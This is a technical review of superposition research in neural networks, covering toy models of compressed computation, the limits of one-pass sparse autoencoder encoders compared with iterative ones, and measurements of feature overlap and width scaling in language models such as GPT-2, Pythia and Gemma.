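In an autoencoder, the target is the input, so the hidden layer doesn't have to be nonlinear. Other experiments use a hidden layer of ReLU neurons to compute something new, such as whether two features are both active. For 0/1 features, a single neuron can do this with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the readout is linear, the network couldn't compute this function without the hidden ReLU. But that doesn't show that a layer which only stores features would benefit from one.

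*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* distinguishes superposition that only carries information through a bottleneck from superposition that helps a network compute. The two can require very different widths. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit proved that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise logical operations, computing n features in superposition takes at least order √(n log n) neurons. Storing n features takes only order log n dimensions if the number of active features is fixed. For the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 inputs, these expressions are about 205 and 8.5, ignoring unknown constants. Shi and colleagues stress that the gap applies to networks that can perform every task in a specified family, so a single task may need fewer neurons.

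The earlier limit on linear decoders applies to computing as well as storing. With a linear readout from m neurons, the R² values of uncorrelated targets with equal variance sum to at most m, however nonlinear the hidden layer is. This helps settle the earlier dispute about whether a trained network had computed more functions than it had neurons.

### One hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features, with only 50 ReLU neurons. A residual connection carried xᵢ around the neurons, so they only had to compute ReLU(xᵢ). Each feature was active with probability p, and active features took values spread evenly between −1 and 1. A network that computes 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignores the rest has an average squared error of 0.083p per feature. The trained network reached about 0.06p and treated all 100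 features alike, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

Bhagat and colleagues, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a side effect of the design. The network first placed the 100 features along random unit vectors in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and at the end it read them out along the same vectors. These vectors overlap slightly, so the residual connection delivered each feature with a little of the others mixed in. The neurons had to correct this as well, which made their real target

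ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M, the mixing matrix, contains the overlaps with their signs reversed.

Bhagat and colleagues trained networks directly on this target and varied M. For small M, the reduction in error was almost proportional to the size of M's entries. With M set to zero, the networks no longer did better than computing half the functions. To check whether M merely made a good solution easier to find, they trained a network with M and then continued training it with M set to zero. The error immediately rose to at least the level reached by computing half the functions.

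The limit on linear readouts explains why. Without mixing, the 100 targets are independent and have equal variance, so a linear readout from 50 hidden neurons can explain at most half of their total variance. Computing 50 of the functions and dropping the rest comes very close to this limit. At p = 0.02, the gap is less than 1%, and it exists only because this strategy outputs zero for the dropped functions instead of their means.

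Mixing correlates the targets, which lowers the limit. If M is symmetric, the variance of the target along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λ is approximately

(p/3)(½ + λ + λ²).

For moderate negative λ, this is less than the p/6 that every direction has without mixing. A network can therefore drop the directions with the most negative eigenvalues and have less than half the error of dropping every direction in the unmixed task. For 100 random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the formula gives a lowest possible error of about 0.057p, close to the trained network's 0.06p. Bhagat and colleagues also found that the learned neuron directions lay mostly in the space of M's top 50 eigenvectors, as expected from this account. The gain came from correlations in the labels, which a network can exploit much as PCA does.

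### A fourth-power loss

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a version without the residual connection, so the target was ReLU(x). They again used 100 features and 50 neurons, with two features active on average. When they minimised squared error, the network computed half the functions well and did not compute the rest. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, the network learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave the same kind of solution.

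In that solution, each feature has a codeword of five to seven neurons. Its weights are about 0.34 to those neurons and about −0.02 to the others. About a dozen features share each neuron. To test whether the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's hidden values onto another feature's codeword with the same number of neurons. The strongest output switched to the second feature every time.

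They also replaced the trained codewords with designed ones, leaving only the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the readout adjustable. With random codewords of five neurons, the loss was 1.9 times the trained network's. It fell to 1.12 times after they swapped connections to reduce the overlaps between codewords and gave every neuron the same number of features. Small, even overlaps seem to matter much more than which neurons belong to which codeword.

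The linear-readout limit still holds, so the shared code can't have a noticeably lower total squared error than the half-and-half network. If it spreads its error evenly over the 100 functions, it can explain only about half the variance of each one. What the new loss changes is the price of that error. Suppose a single feature is active with value 1:

- **Half-and-half network:** The error is 0 if the feature is one of the 50 that the network computes, and 1 otherwise. Both the squared error and the fourth-power error average 0.5.
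- **Shared code:** Suppose the feature's own output is 0.5 and each of the other 99 outputs is off by about 0.05. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, as before. The fourth powers add up to only about 0.063.

The shared code is no better by one measure but eight times better by the other. The trained network reads active features at reduced strength, as in this example. The width, the data and the form of the encoder were the same under both losses, so the difference in loss accounts for the switch to sharing.

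The hidden code is close to linear, although the network needs the ReLU to separate positive from negative inputs. If we take the positive part of each xᵢ as the feature, an active feature adds a nearly fixed pattern to the neurons in its codeword. The main exception is when another input is negative and its codeword shares some of those neurons, because it cancels part of the pattern.

### Computing every pairwise AND

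In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) gave a one-layer network a harder task. The network received 100 inputs that were each 0 or 1, usually with exactly three active, and had to report for each of the 4,950 pairs whether both inputs were active. The hidden layer had 1,000 ReLU neurons in the standard setting, and a linear readout produced the answers.

Training produced a simple but dense circuit. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no discernible pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Those in class A have the positive weight for both inputs, those in B₁ and B₂ have it for only one, and those in C have the negative weight for both. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, the classes have about 560, 190, 190 and 60 members.

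With a bias of 0.05, and ignoring all other inputs, each class responds as follows:

| Neuron class | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND of the two inputs, and a linear readout can compute it from the average response of each class. A third active input disturbs every neuron, but averaging over many neurons reduces the noise. Every neuron contributes to every output. The trained network kept this shared circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own, and the extra neurons reduced the noise.

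The dense circuit differs from the construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, where each neuron is connected to only a small share of the inputs. Newgas estimates that the dense circuit's noise variance grows as k²/m, and that it is less noisy than that construction as long as k is small compared with √m/log² n. The argument is approximate and its constants are unknown, but its direction agrees with the experiments. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce cruder solutions, particularly when there were no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions was to output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

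The result depends on the loss as well as on sparsity. Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active inputs contributed equally as groups. With three active inputs, there are 4,656, 291 and 3 such pairs, so an output that should be 1 counts about 1,550 times as much as one for a pair with no active input. Under ordinary squared error, the limit on linear readouts would leave at least 78% of the outputs' variance unexplained with 1,000 neurons. The weighting penalizes small false readings on inactive pairs only lightly, and the dense circuit produces many of those. As with the fourth-power loss, a shared code helps because the loss is not a plain sum of squared errors.

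The learned encoder also contributed less than one might expect from its two-valued weights. In an appendix to *Compressed Computation*, Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, which still learned a similar pattern. The two-valued weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor. A random layer of ReLU neurons already responds differently to different combinations of inputs, so training mainly had to find a linear readout that could use those differences.

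## Experiments on reading features back out of a compressed vector

The encoders in the previous section compressed features or computed with them. An SAE encoder instead reads feature values out of a network's compressed vector h, usually with a single linear map followed by a ReLU.

### Why one pass falls short

A ReLU can set the readings of inactive features to zero, but it can't correct the reading of an active one. In the three-colour code, red at 1 with green at 0.5 gives the same red reading, 0.75, as red at 0.75 on its own. To distinguish the two cases, the encoder would have to combine the red reading with the others.

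O'Neill and colleagues build their proof of the amortisation gap on this limit. Suppose at most k of n features are active, with k at least 2, and a linear map compresses them to m dimensions, fewer than n, in a way that still allows compressed sensing to recover them. Then no encoder of the form ReLU(Vh) recovers every such input exactly. The proof compares what the encoder must do for one active feature with what it must do for two:

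1. Let M = VW, the matrix that turns feature values into readings before the ReLU. Its rank is at most m.
2. When feature j is active alone, its own reading must equal its value. All other readings must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes them.
3. When features i and j are both active, the reading of i is its own value plus the leak from j. The total must equal the value of i, so the leak must be exactly zero.
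4. The same holds for every pair, so M is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal. Such a matrix has rank n, which contradicts step 1.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of values on every allowed input, and it gives no minimum size for the error. It is compatible with older results, which O'Neill and colleagues discuss, showing that a ReLU encoder can approximately recover most randomly drawn inputs. It also doesn't rule out using one ReLU step to identify which features are active, which is possible when k is small enough. The theorem applies only to a single pass, because the rank of one matrix doesn't limit an encoder with several layers or iterations.

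When h is noisy, even a perfect encoder can only give the probability that a feature is active. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, prove that an encoder can't compute this probability exactly in one pass if at least one other feature's direction is neither parallel nor perpendicular to that feature's. The proof assumes independent 0/1 features and normally distributed noise, but it holds for any function in place of the ReLU.

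For example, a wet lawn could mean rain or a sprinkler, but only rain can wet the roof next to it. If the roof is soaked or completely dry, we already know whether it rained, so a slightly different roof reading should hardly change our estimate for the sprinkler. If the roof is damp, the same small difference should change it a lot. The right weight on the roof reading therefore depends on the input, whereas a linear map has fixed weights. The result doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest readings, because each feature's output then also depends on the other readings.

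### Gains on synthetic data

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and exactly 3 features active at a time. They compared the one-pass encoder with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has a hidden layer, and with methods that search for a sparse code separately for each input. They scored each method by its mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the average absolute correlation between each true feature and the learned feature paired with it, where 1 is a perfect score.

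An SAE normally has to learn both a dictionary, which is the set of directions to look for, and how to read feature values. O'Neill and colleagues separated the two tasks by supplying the true feature values, the true dictionary or neither.

| Supplied in training | How well the methods recovered feature values |
|---|---|
| True feature values | An MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the one-pass encoder |
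| True dictionary | MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the one-pass encoder, and a search starting from the SAE's output scored highest |
| Neither | The one-pass encoder, the MLP and a search using the SAE's dictionary scored about the same; sparse coding, which also learned its dictionary by search, scored over 10% higher |

The MLP's gain with known values requires far more computation at this size. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,024 units takes about 24,600 multiplications per input, compared with 128 for the one-pass encoder. MLPs of every width needed about the same total training computation to pass the one-pass encoder's final score.

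O'Neill and colleagues repeated this test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, using 500,000 examples. The MLP's advantage was slightly larger, and it overtook the one-pass encoder at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations. With 1,024 hidden units, the MLP needed only about six times as many multiplications per input as the one-pass encoder. But they ran the larger test only with known feature values, so it measures what each encoder can learn from values that aren't available when training an SAE on a real network.

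When O'Neill and colleagues supplied neither, the MLP's advantage in reading values almost disappeared, although its dictionary was about 10% better than the SAE's. That comparison used only 1,024 training examples. Sparse coding may also have been favoured because active feature values came from a normal distribution, so half were negative. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, as in the proof, they could not output negative values, but sparse coding's search could.

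They then trained SAEs with 16,896 learned directions on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a language model with 768 hidden dimensions. The MLP encoder had a lower normalised reconstruction error than the one-pass encoder (0.055 against 0.061) and used fewer active features on average (31 against 36). To score interpretability, one copy of GPT-4o described each feature from the words that activated it most, and another predicted from the description where the feature would be active. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the MLP's features and about 0.6 for the one-pass encoder's. An iterative search also scored about 0.6, which O'Neill and colleagues attributed to poor tuning. They could not explain why the MLP's lead was so large.

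In the synthetic tests, nonlinear readers did better than linear ones even though the compressed vector was exactly Wx, so none of these results suggests that GPT-2 compresses its features nonlinearly.

### Combinations missing from the training data

A readout method can also score well on familiar inputs by relying on which features usually occur together. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when features occur in different combinations.

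The three-colour code shows why this is a problem for linear readers. Let the label be "red is above 0.5", and allow at most two colours at a time. In the space of feature values, a flat plane separates the two classes. In the hidden layer, no straight line can:

- Red at 0.6 with green at 1 gives h = (0.1, 0.87), where the label is yes.
- Red at 0.6 with blue at 1 gives h = (0.1, −0.87), where the label is also yes.
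- Red at 0.1 alone gives h = (0.1, 0), where the label is no.

The last point is halfway between the other two, so if those two are on the same side of a line, the last point is on that side too.

Suppose the training data mix red with green and green with blue, but never red with blue. The linear reading h₁ + 0.58h₂ equals the amount of red in every red–green mixture and is never positive for a green–blue mixture. A threshold at 0.5 therefore detects whether red is above 0.5 without any mistakes in training. But for a red–blue mixture, the reading equals the amount of red minus the amount of blue. If both amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold misses three quarters of the red–blue mixtures in which red is above 0.5.

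Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 50 to 10,000 features. The label was whether the first feature exceeded 0.5. In training, that feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test only with features from the second half. A search given the true directions classified about 97% of the unseen combinations correctly at every size, so the information had survived compression. With up to 500 features, a search using a learned dictionary reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on h. Classifiers trained on SAE outputs had no consistent advantage over classifiers trained on h itself.

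More data helped the search but not the SAEs. With 100 features, 47 dimensions and 10 active features, the search's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 examples.

### Encoder or dictionary?

To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the search. This made little difference for most SAE types, and their MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. The search reached 0.75 to 0.95 when it learned its own dictionary. The vectors in the SAEs' dictionaries had the right lengths but often pointed in the wrong directions, which no encoding method can correct. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor.

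TopK SAEs were an exception on small problems. With 100 features, the directions they learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and they reached an MCC of about 0.87 on unseen combinations. This is hard to reconcile with their MCC of 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training-set size, so their quality at this scale is uncertain. With 5,000 features, they lost the advantage. A TopK SAE activated about the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct. The search also failed to learn good directions at that size.

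*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that better methods of reading out features helped little when the dictionary was fixed. In a sparsely connected SAE, refitting the values of the selected features by least squares lowered the relative error by 0.024 but took 2.6 times as much computation. With an ordinary dense dictionary, a full search was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

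These swaps show where the fault lies in the finished SAE, but not what caused it. An SAE learns its dictionary from the values its encoder outputs, so a poor encoder can produce a poor dictionary, and swapping in a better encoder afterwards can't repair it. Vafaii and colleagues make this point, and it fits the synthetic result of O'Neill and colleagues, where training with an MLP encoder gave better directions. A fair test of an encoder therefore has to use it during training too.

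The differences are small on language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with the search's feature values, 95.6% with the raw hidden vector and 94.6% with a TopK SAE. These datasets don't withhold known combinations of concepts, so the test can't show whether SAEs fail on unseen combinations in real text.

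### One residual update

Iterative encoders check their estimate against h and correct it. Let U be the matrix of learned directions and x̂ the current estimate of the feature values. The residual is the part of h that the estimate doesn't explain:

r = h − Ux̂.

Suppose two features have values 1 and 0.5 and directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6. The compressed vector is then h = (1.3, 0.4). Its inner products with the two directions are 1.3 and 1.1. Both are too high because each includes 0.6 times the other feature's value.

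Matching pursuit, a greedy method, starts with x̂ = 0 and handles one feature at a time. It picks the first feature, which has the larger reading, and sets its value to 1.3. Subtracting 1.3·(1, 0) from h leaves the residual (0, 0.4). The second feature's reading of this residual is 0.32, which becomes its value. This removes the leak into the second reading, but the first value is still too high, and the second is now too low because part of its contribution was counted in the first.

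Iterative hard thresholding corrects all the values together. One update is

x̂ ← keep the k largest entries of (x̂ + ηU′r), then apply ReLU,

where η is a step size. Starting from 1.3 and 1.1, the estimate explains too much, and the residual is (−0.66, −0.48). The inner products of this residual with the two directions are −0.66 and −0.78. With η = 0.6, the new estimates are 0.90 and 0.63, much closer to 1 and 0.5. Each further update removes about a quarter of the remaining error. The search that Barin-Pacela and colleagues used, called FISTA, works similarly, but it shrinks all values towards zero instead of keeping a fixed number, and it adds momentum to speed up convergence.

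Each update uses a linear map, but the residual depends on which features the encoder has already selected, so repeated updates can avoid the rank limit. They also let evidence for one feature reduce the estimate for another, just as the wet roof makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on.

### Matching pursuit against iterative thresholding

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built matching pursuit into an SAE, the MP-SAE, and trained its dictionary through the greedy steps. They designed it for hierarchies, such as a general concept with several special cases, where the encoder can fit the general part first and then fit the specific part to what remains. In a synthetic hierarchy of 20 concepts, only the MP-SAE recovered the relations both between and within levels, as long as the overlap within levels wasn't too high. On four vision models, it explained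 more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active features.

The IHT-SAE, which Vompa introduced in September 2026, starts from the output of a TopK encoder and refines it by iterative hard thresholding with learned step sizes. An MP-SAE needs about one step per active feature, but the IHT-SAE can revise many values in each step, so its number of steps doesn't have to match the number of active features.

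Vompa compared the two on CLIP, an image model, and Qwen3-4B, a language model, with at most 32 active features. The table shows averages over three training runs. "Added loss" is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector.

| SAE encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
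| IHT-SAE, 4 updates | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 updates | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 updates | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

The MP-SAE had the best average on both models. On CLIP, the IHT-SAE came close with eight updates, which take about half as much computation as the MP-SAE's 32 greedy steps. On Qwen3-4B, the IHT-SAE was far behind, and using more than four updates made it worse than the one-pass encoder. All the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance on Qwen3-4B, so reconstruction error alone would not have shown the threefold difference in added loss.

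Vompa attributes the contrast to the sizes of the feature values. In the language model, a few values are enormous and the rest fall off steeply. A huge value leaks into the readings of many other features, and matching pursuit subtracts it before reading them. CLIP's values are more even, so the order of subtraction matters less and joint correction does nearly as well. The IHT-SAE is therefore most attractive when values are similar in size, the number of active features is unknown or computation is limited. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only two models.

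### Better reconstruction can mean worse features

A stronger encoder has more ways to reconstruct h, including from the wrong features. Suppose two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both active with a value of 1, so h = (1, 1), and an inactive feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71). Matching pursuit picks the inactive feature with a value of 1.41 and reconstructs h perfectly. Any search for the fewest features would do the same.

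Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found this kind of failure at scale in *SynthSAEBench*. Their synthetic data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on average, and include correlations and hierarchies among the features. They gave each SAE only 4,096 learned directions, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer directions than there are features. The MP-SAE reconstructed h best but was poor at recovering the true features. Reducing the number of dimensions, which made features overlap more, improved its reconstruction but worsened its recovery of features. A Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that its first few features must give a usable reconstruction on their own, was best at detecting true features but reconstructed h poorly.

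Iterative encoders don't have to overfit. Vafaii and colleagues built one, BeFOND, that estimates the probability that each feature is active and uses a learning rule designed not to neglect rare features. On the same benchmark, but with as many learned directions as true features, BeFOND recovered the features better than the one-pass SAEs they tested. In a separate comparison, its lead grew as features overlapped more, and recovery got worse when they removed the interactions between overlapping features. But another iterative encoder, with a more conventional learning rule, did worse than the one-pass SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, so iterative encoding evidently also needs a good way to learn the dictionary.

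### Features that the network may not use

Even a feature that correctly describes the input may have been computed by the SAE encoder rather than the network. A powerful encoder could combine "mentions a dog" and "mentions a vet" into "the dog is ill", even if the network never does. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have preferred simple encoders for this reason. They reply that a transformer builds its hidden vectors through many rounds of computation, so limiting the encoder to a single linear map is too strict, and they point to the MLP's high interpretability scores. But a feature can be easy to describe and still play no part in the network's computation, so the scores don't resolve the objection.

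Interventions are better evidence, because if the network uses a feature, changing its value in h should change the output predictably and leave unrelated behaviour alone. The RAVEL benchmark tests this with facts about entities, scoring both how often an intervention changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others. On Gemma-2-2B, with 524,288 learned features, BeFOND scored 0.80 and 0.85 on these two measures, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 for the best one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data. So BeFOND's features give better control over the model. But its dictionary also differed from the SAE's, and better feature directions could explain the gain even if the network never uses the more accurate readings.

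To tell these explanations apart, researchers could fix one dictionary and collect inputs where one-pass and iterative encoders disagree about a feature. They could then check which encoder's reading predicts the network's behaviour, and whether removing the feature changes that behaviour as predicted. The answer could depend on how far downstream they look. A neuron that reads h directly has the same limits as a one-pass SAE encoder, but later layers could combine several such readings.

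## What trained language models show

Language models come without a list of features, so researchers have to test substitutes, such as vocabulary tokens, the directions an SAE learns or the model's neurons. Their results depend partly on which substitute they choose.

### Overlap and loss in open models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats tokens, the words and word fragments in a language model's input and output, as the features. A model's last matrix has one row of m numbers per token, and the inner product of that row with the final hidden vector determines the token's predicted probability. There are tens of thousands of tokens and m is at most a few thousand, so the rows have to overlap.

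Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After scaling every row to length 1, they found that the squared overlap averaged roughly 1/m over all pairs. No row had zero length before scaling, so they concluded that the models represent every token and are in strong superposition.

They also measured each model's prediction loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

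loss = C/mᵃ + constant,

with a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The constant covers whatever extra width can't remove, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, so the rest of the loss falls almost in inverse proportion to the width.

A version of the standard toy model with 10,240 features behaves similarly. Liu and colleagues gave the features unequal frequencies and used a penalty on the weights during training to control how much the features shared dimensions. When the penalty pulled every direction towards length 1, the network stored all the features, and the exponent was between 0.89 and 1.01 for three very different frequency distributions. When the penalty suppressed sharing, the loss depended on the frequencies. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^(−γ), with γ above 1, a network without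 sharing has an exponent of about γ − 1. Token frequencies have a γ close to 1, so without sharing the loss would barely fall with width.

The overlap measurement adds little to this argument. By the trace argument, the average squared overlap of n unit vectors in m dimensions is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)). Guo and colleagues note that the average for random vectors is about 1/m. For 50,000 tokens in 1,000 dimensions, these values are 0.00098 and 0.001, so almost any well-spread set of rows would match the prediction, even before training. The measurements were also so noisy that Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them. And overlap between token rows provides little evidence about whether features such as "mentions a dog" share dimensions in the middle of the network.

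The loss is more informative, but something other than interference could explain it. Wider models in these families are also deeper. The parameter count grows roughly as width squared times depth, and Liu and colleagues found that it grows as about m^2.5, so depth grows roughly as the square root of m. A loss that fell with the inverse square of depth would therefore also fall roughly as 1/m. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss must come from depth, but they don't know its form. They also discuss an earlier model in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent noise. Averaging the noise gives a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, although they argue that this applies mainly to networks with spare capacity.

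### Narrow students of a larger model

Separating width from depth requires models that differ in width but have the same number of layers. Sarkar and Deka (*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, 2026) trained such models by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The five students also had 24 layers, with widths from 128 to 1,024.

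Sarkar and Deka assume that a layer of width m can hold m/(p ln(1/p)) features, where p is the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active. Guo and colleagues derived the same expression for partial representation in toy models. A student model that is too narrow to hold all the teacher's features loses the least important ones, and their importance determines the lowest loss the student can reach. To estimate the critical width, below which this happens, Sarkar and Deka trained an SAE on layer 12 of the teacher. It had 28,665 features in use, each active on 0.76% of tokens on average. The formula then gives about 27 features per dimension and a critical width of about 1,065.

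The formula calculates lost importance. To convert this to distillation loss, Sarkar and Deka fitted a conversion factor of 8.97 and used the loss of the student as wide as the teacher as the baseline. The losses below measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, in nats per token.

| Student's width | Features kept, by the formula | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
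| 128 | 3,446 | 1.299 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.945 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.686 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.587 | 0.586 |

Much of the apparently good fit comes from the baseline. At width 768, the loss is 0.066 above the baseline, and the formula accounts for only 0.014 of that.

A lack of dimensions can't explain the baseline, because the widest student has the same architecture as the teacher and would have zero loss with the teacher's weights. Sarkar and Deka call the remaining 0.586 an architectural baseline, but short training seems a more likely cause. The students trained on only about 490 million tokens, and the narrowest one was still improving slightly when its main run ended.

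The critical width has a similar problem, because it is larger than the teacher's width. According to the formula, a layer with 1,024 dimensions must drop 1,097 of the 28,665 features, yet the SAE extracted all of them from a layer of that width. The formula therefore can't be a strict limit. In the toy model, it describes how many features are stored after training, which may be fewer than a layer could hold.

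All five students were also narrower than the critical width of 1,065, so the experiment did not test whether the floor disappears above it. Sarkar and Deka fitted a second curve to the same losses, 11.6·m^(−0.47) + 0.13, which matches them even better. For a student of width 2,048, this curve predicts a loss of about 0.45, while the feature-counting formula predicts a loss no lower than 0.586. Training that student would help to decide between the two predictions. The exponent of 0.47 is also far from the exponent of 1 in the inverse-width law, though these students were trained briefly and on a different loss.

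Sarkar and Deka then used linear probes to check whether the narrow students had kept six properties of a passage, such as whether it is in French or contains code. Even at width 128, the probes were within three percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. They infer that narrow students lose thousands of fine-grained features rather than broad concepts. That is plausible, but they did not test any fine-grained feature individually, and six broad concepts would fit in 128 dimensions without sharing any. The narrowest student also had only 18 million parameters, compared with the teacher's 405 million, so it may have been unable to compute some features that it had room to store.

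### Counting effective features

Sarkar and Deka counted every SAE feature that was active often enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, instead give less weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. They add up each feature's activations over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives its share sᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

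F = exp( −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ ).

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is 2.56. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they measure superposition as F/m. A value above 1 means the layer is in superposition.

Contrary to that interpretation, unequal features can overlap even when F/m is below 1. A linear decoder needs four dimensions to read four uncorrelated features without error, however rarely some of them are active. In a layer with three dimensions, the unequal features above give F/m = 0.85, although their four directions can't all be perpendicular. A value above 1 shows that the SAE uses more than m directions, because F can't exceed the number of directions in use, but it doesn't show that the network uses them too.

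To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models with 20 features and five hidden dimensions, at different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values of F from each model's weights, then estimated F using an SAE trained only on the hidden vectors. The estimates and reference values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the method can rank toy models by how much their features share dimensions, but an SAE's task is much easier with 20 independent features than with a language model.

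The count also depends on the SAE's settings. Bereska and colleagues varied the size of the SAE on a small network that computed parities, a task that limits the number of meaningful features. F levelled off as the SAE grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing under a weak penalty because the SAE split features into finer pieces. A very strong penalty made the features disappear. They therefore recommend comparing F between networks only under identical SAE settings and not treating it as an absolute count.

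In an early MLP layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found about 21,000 SAE features that were active at least sometimes. They give the effective number as 5,600 in one part of their paper and 10,000 in another. The layer's output has only 512 dimensions, so both figures imply that features share dimensions heavily. The pattern across layers is easier to interpret than the exact number. The effective count peaked early, fell in the middle layers and rose again before a final decline.

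Results on other networks only partly matched expectations from the toy models. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences. As the width fell, F/m rose to about 1, but further compression made the networks fail instead of raising the ratio. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the features of these tasks are not sparse enough to share dimensions. In image classifiers, training against adversarial inputs sometimes reduced the number of effective features and sometimes increased it, depending on task difficulty and network size. The increases contradict the prediction, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to Elhage and colleagues, that such training should always reduce sharing.

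### Errors and circles

An SAE never reconstructs a hidden vector exactly. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark fitted the best linear map from h to the error vector and found that it predicted about half of the error. They call the other half nonlinear error. Compared with the predictable half, it seemed to contain fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn, and new SAEs trained on it did worse.

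SAE error that can't be predicted linearly from h doesn't prove that the model compressed something nonlinearly. The three-colour code is exactly Wx, yet it can produce such error. An SAE that has the true colour directions and reads them with a single ReLU step reconstructs pure red and pure green perfectly, so its error is zero at h = (1, 0) and at h = (−0.5, 0.87). These two vectors span the plane, so a linear map that predicts both errors correctly must predict zero error everywhere. But for red at 1 with green at 0.5, h is (0.75, 0.43), and the SAE reads red at 0.75 and green at 0, which leaves an error of (0, 0.43).

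The amortisation gap contributes to this error but is probably not its main cause in language models. When Engels, Riggs and Tegmark replaced the SAE's encoder with a search that used the same learned directions, the nonlinear error fell only slightly. Wrong or missing directions could still explain much of the rest, since a search can't correct them. One would have to rule out these faults in the SAE before attributing the error to the language model's own encoding.

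Some features also seem to need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that such circles violate their assumption that every feature is a single direction.

A circle doesn't require a nonlinear encoder, however. Suppose the model represents a day at angle θ by adding

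cos θ · u + sin θ · v

to the hidden vector, where u and v are fixed perpendicular directions. This is not linear in θ, but it is linear in the two features cos θ and sin θ. It is also linear in seven 0/1 features, one for each day, if each day has its own direction in the plane. Seven directions in two dimensions overlap heavily, but this does little harm when only one day is active at a time. The toy autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues learned a circle of months although their encoder was linear by construction.

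In a July 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers separate the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly, meaning roughly that they add and scale like vectors. They consider linearity much more important. Researchers could adapt most interpretability methods to features with several dimensions, but not easily to features that don't add like vectors.

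We can test additivity by comparing four inputs: one with feature A, one with feature B, one with both and one with neither. With a linear encoder,

h(both) − h(A) − h(B) + h(neither) = 0.

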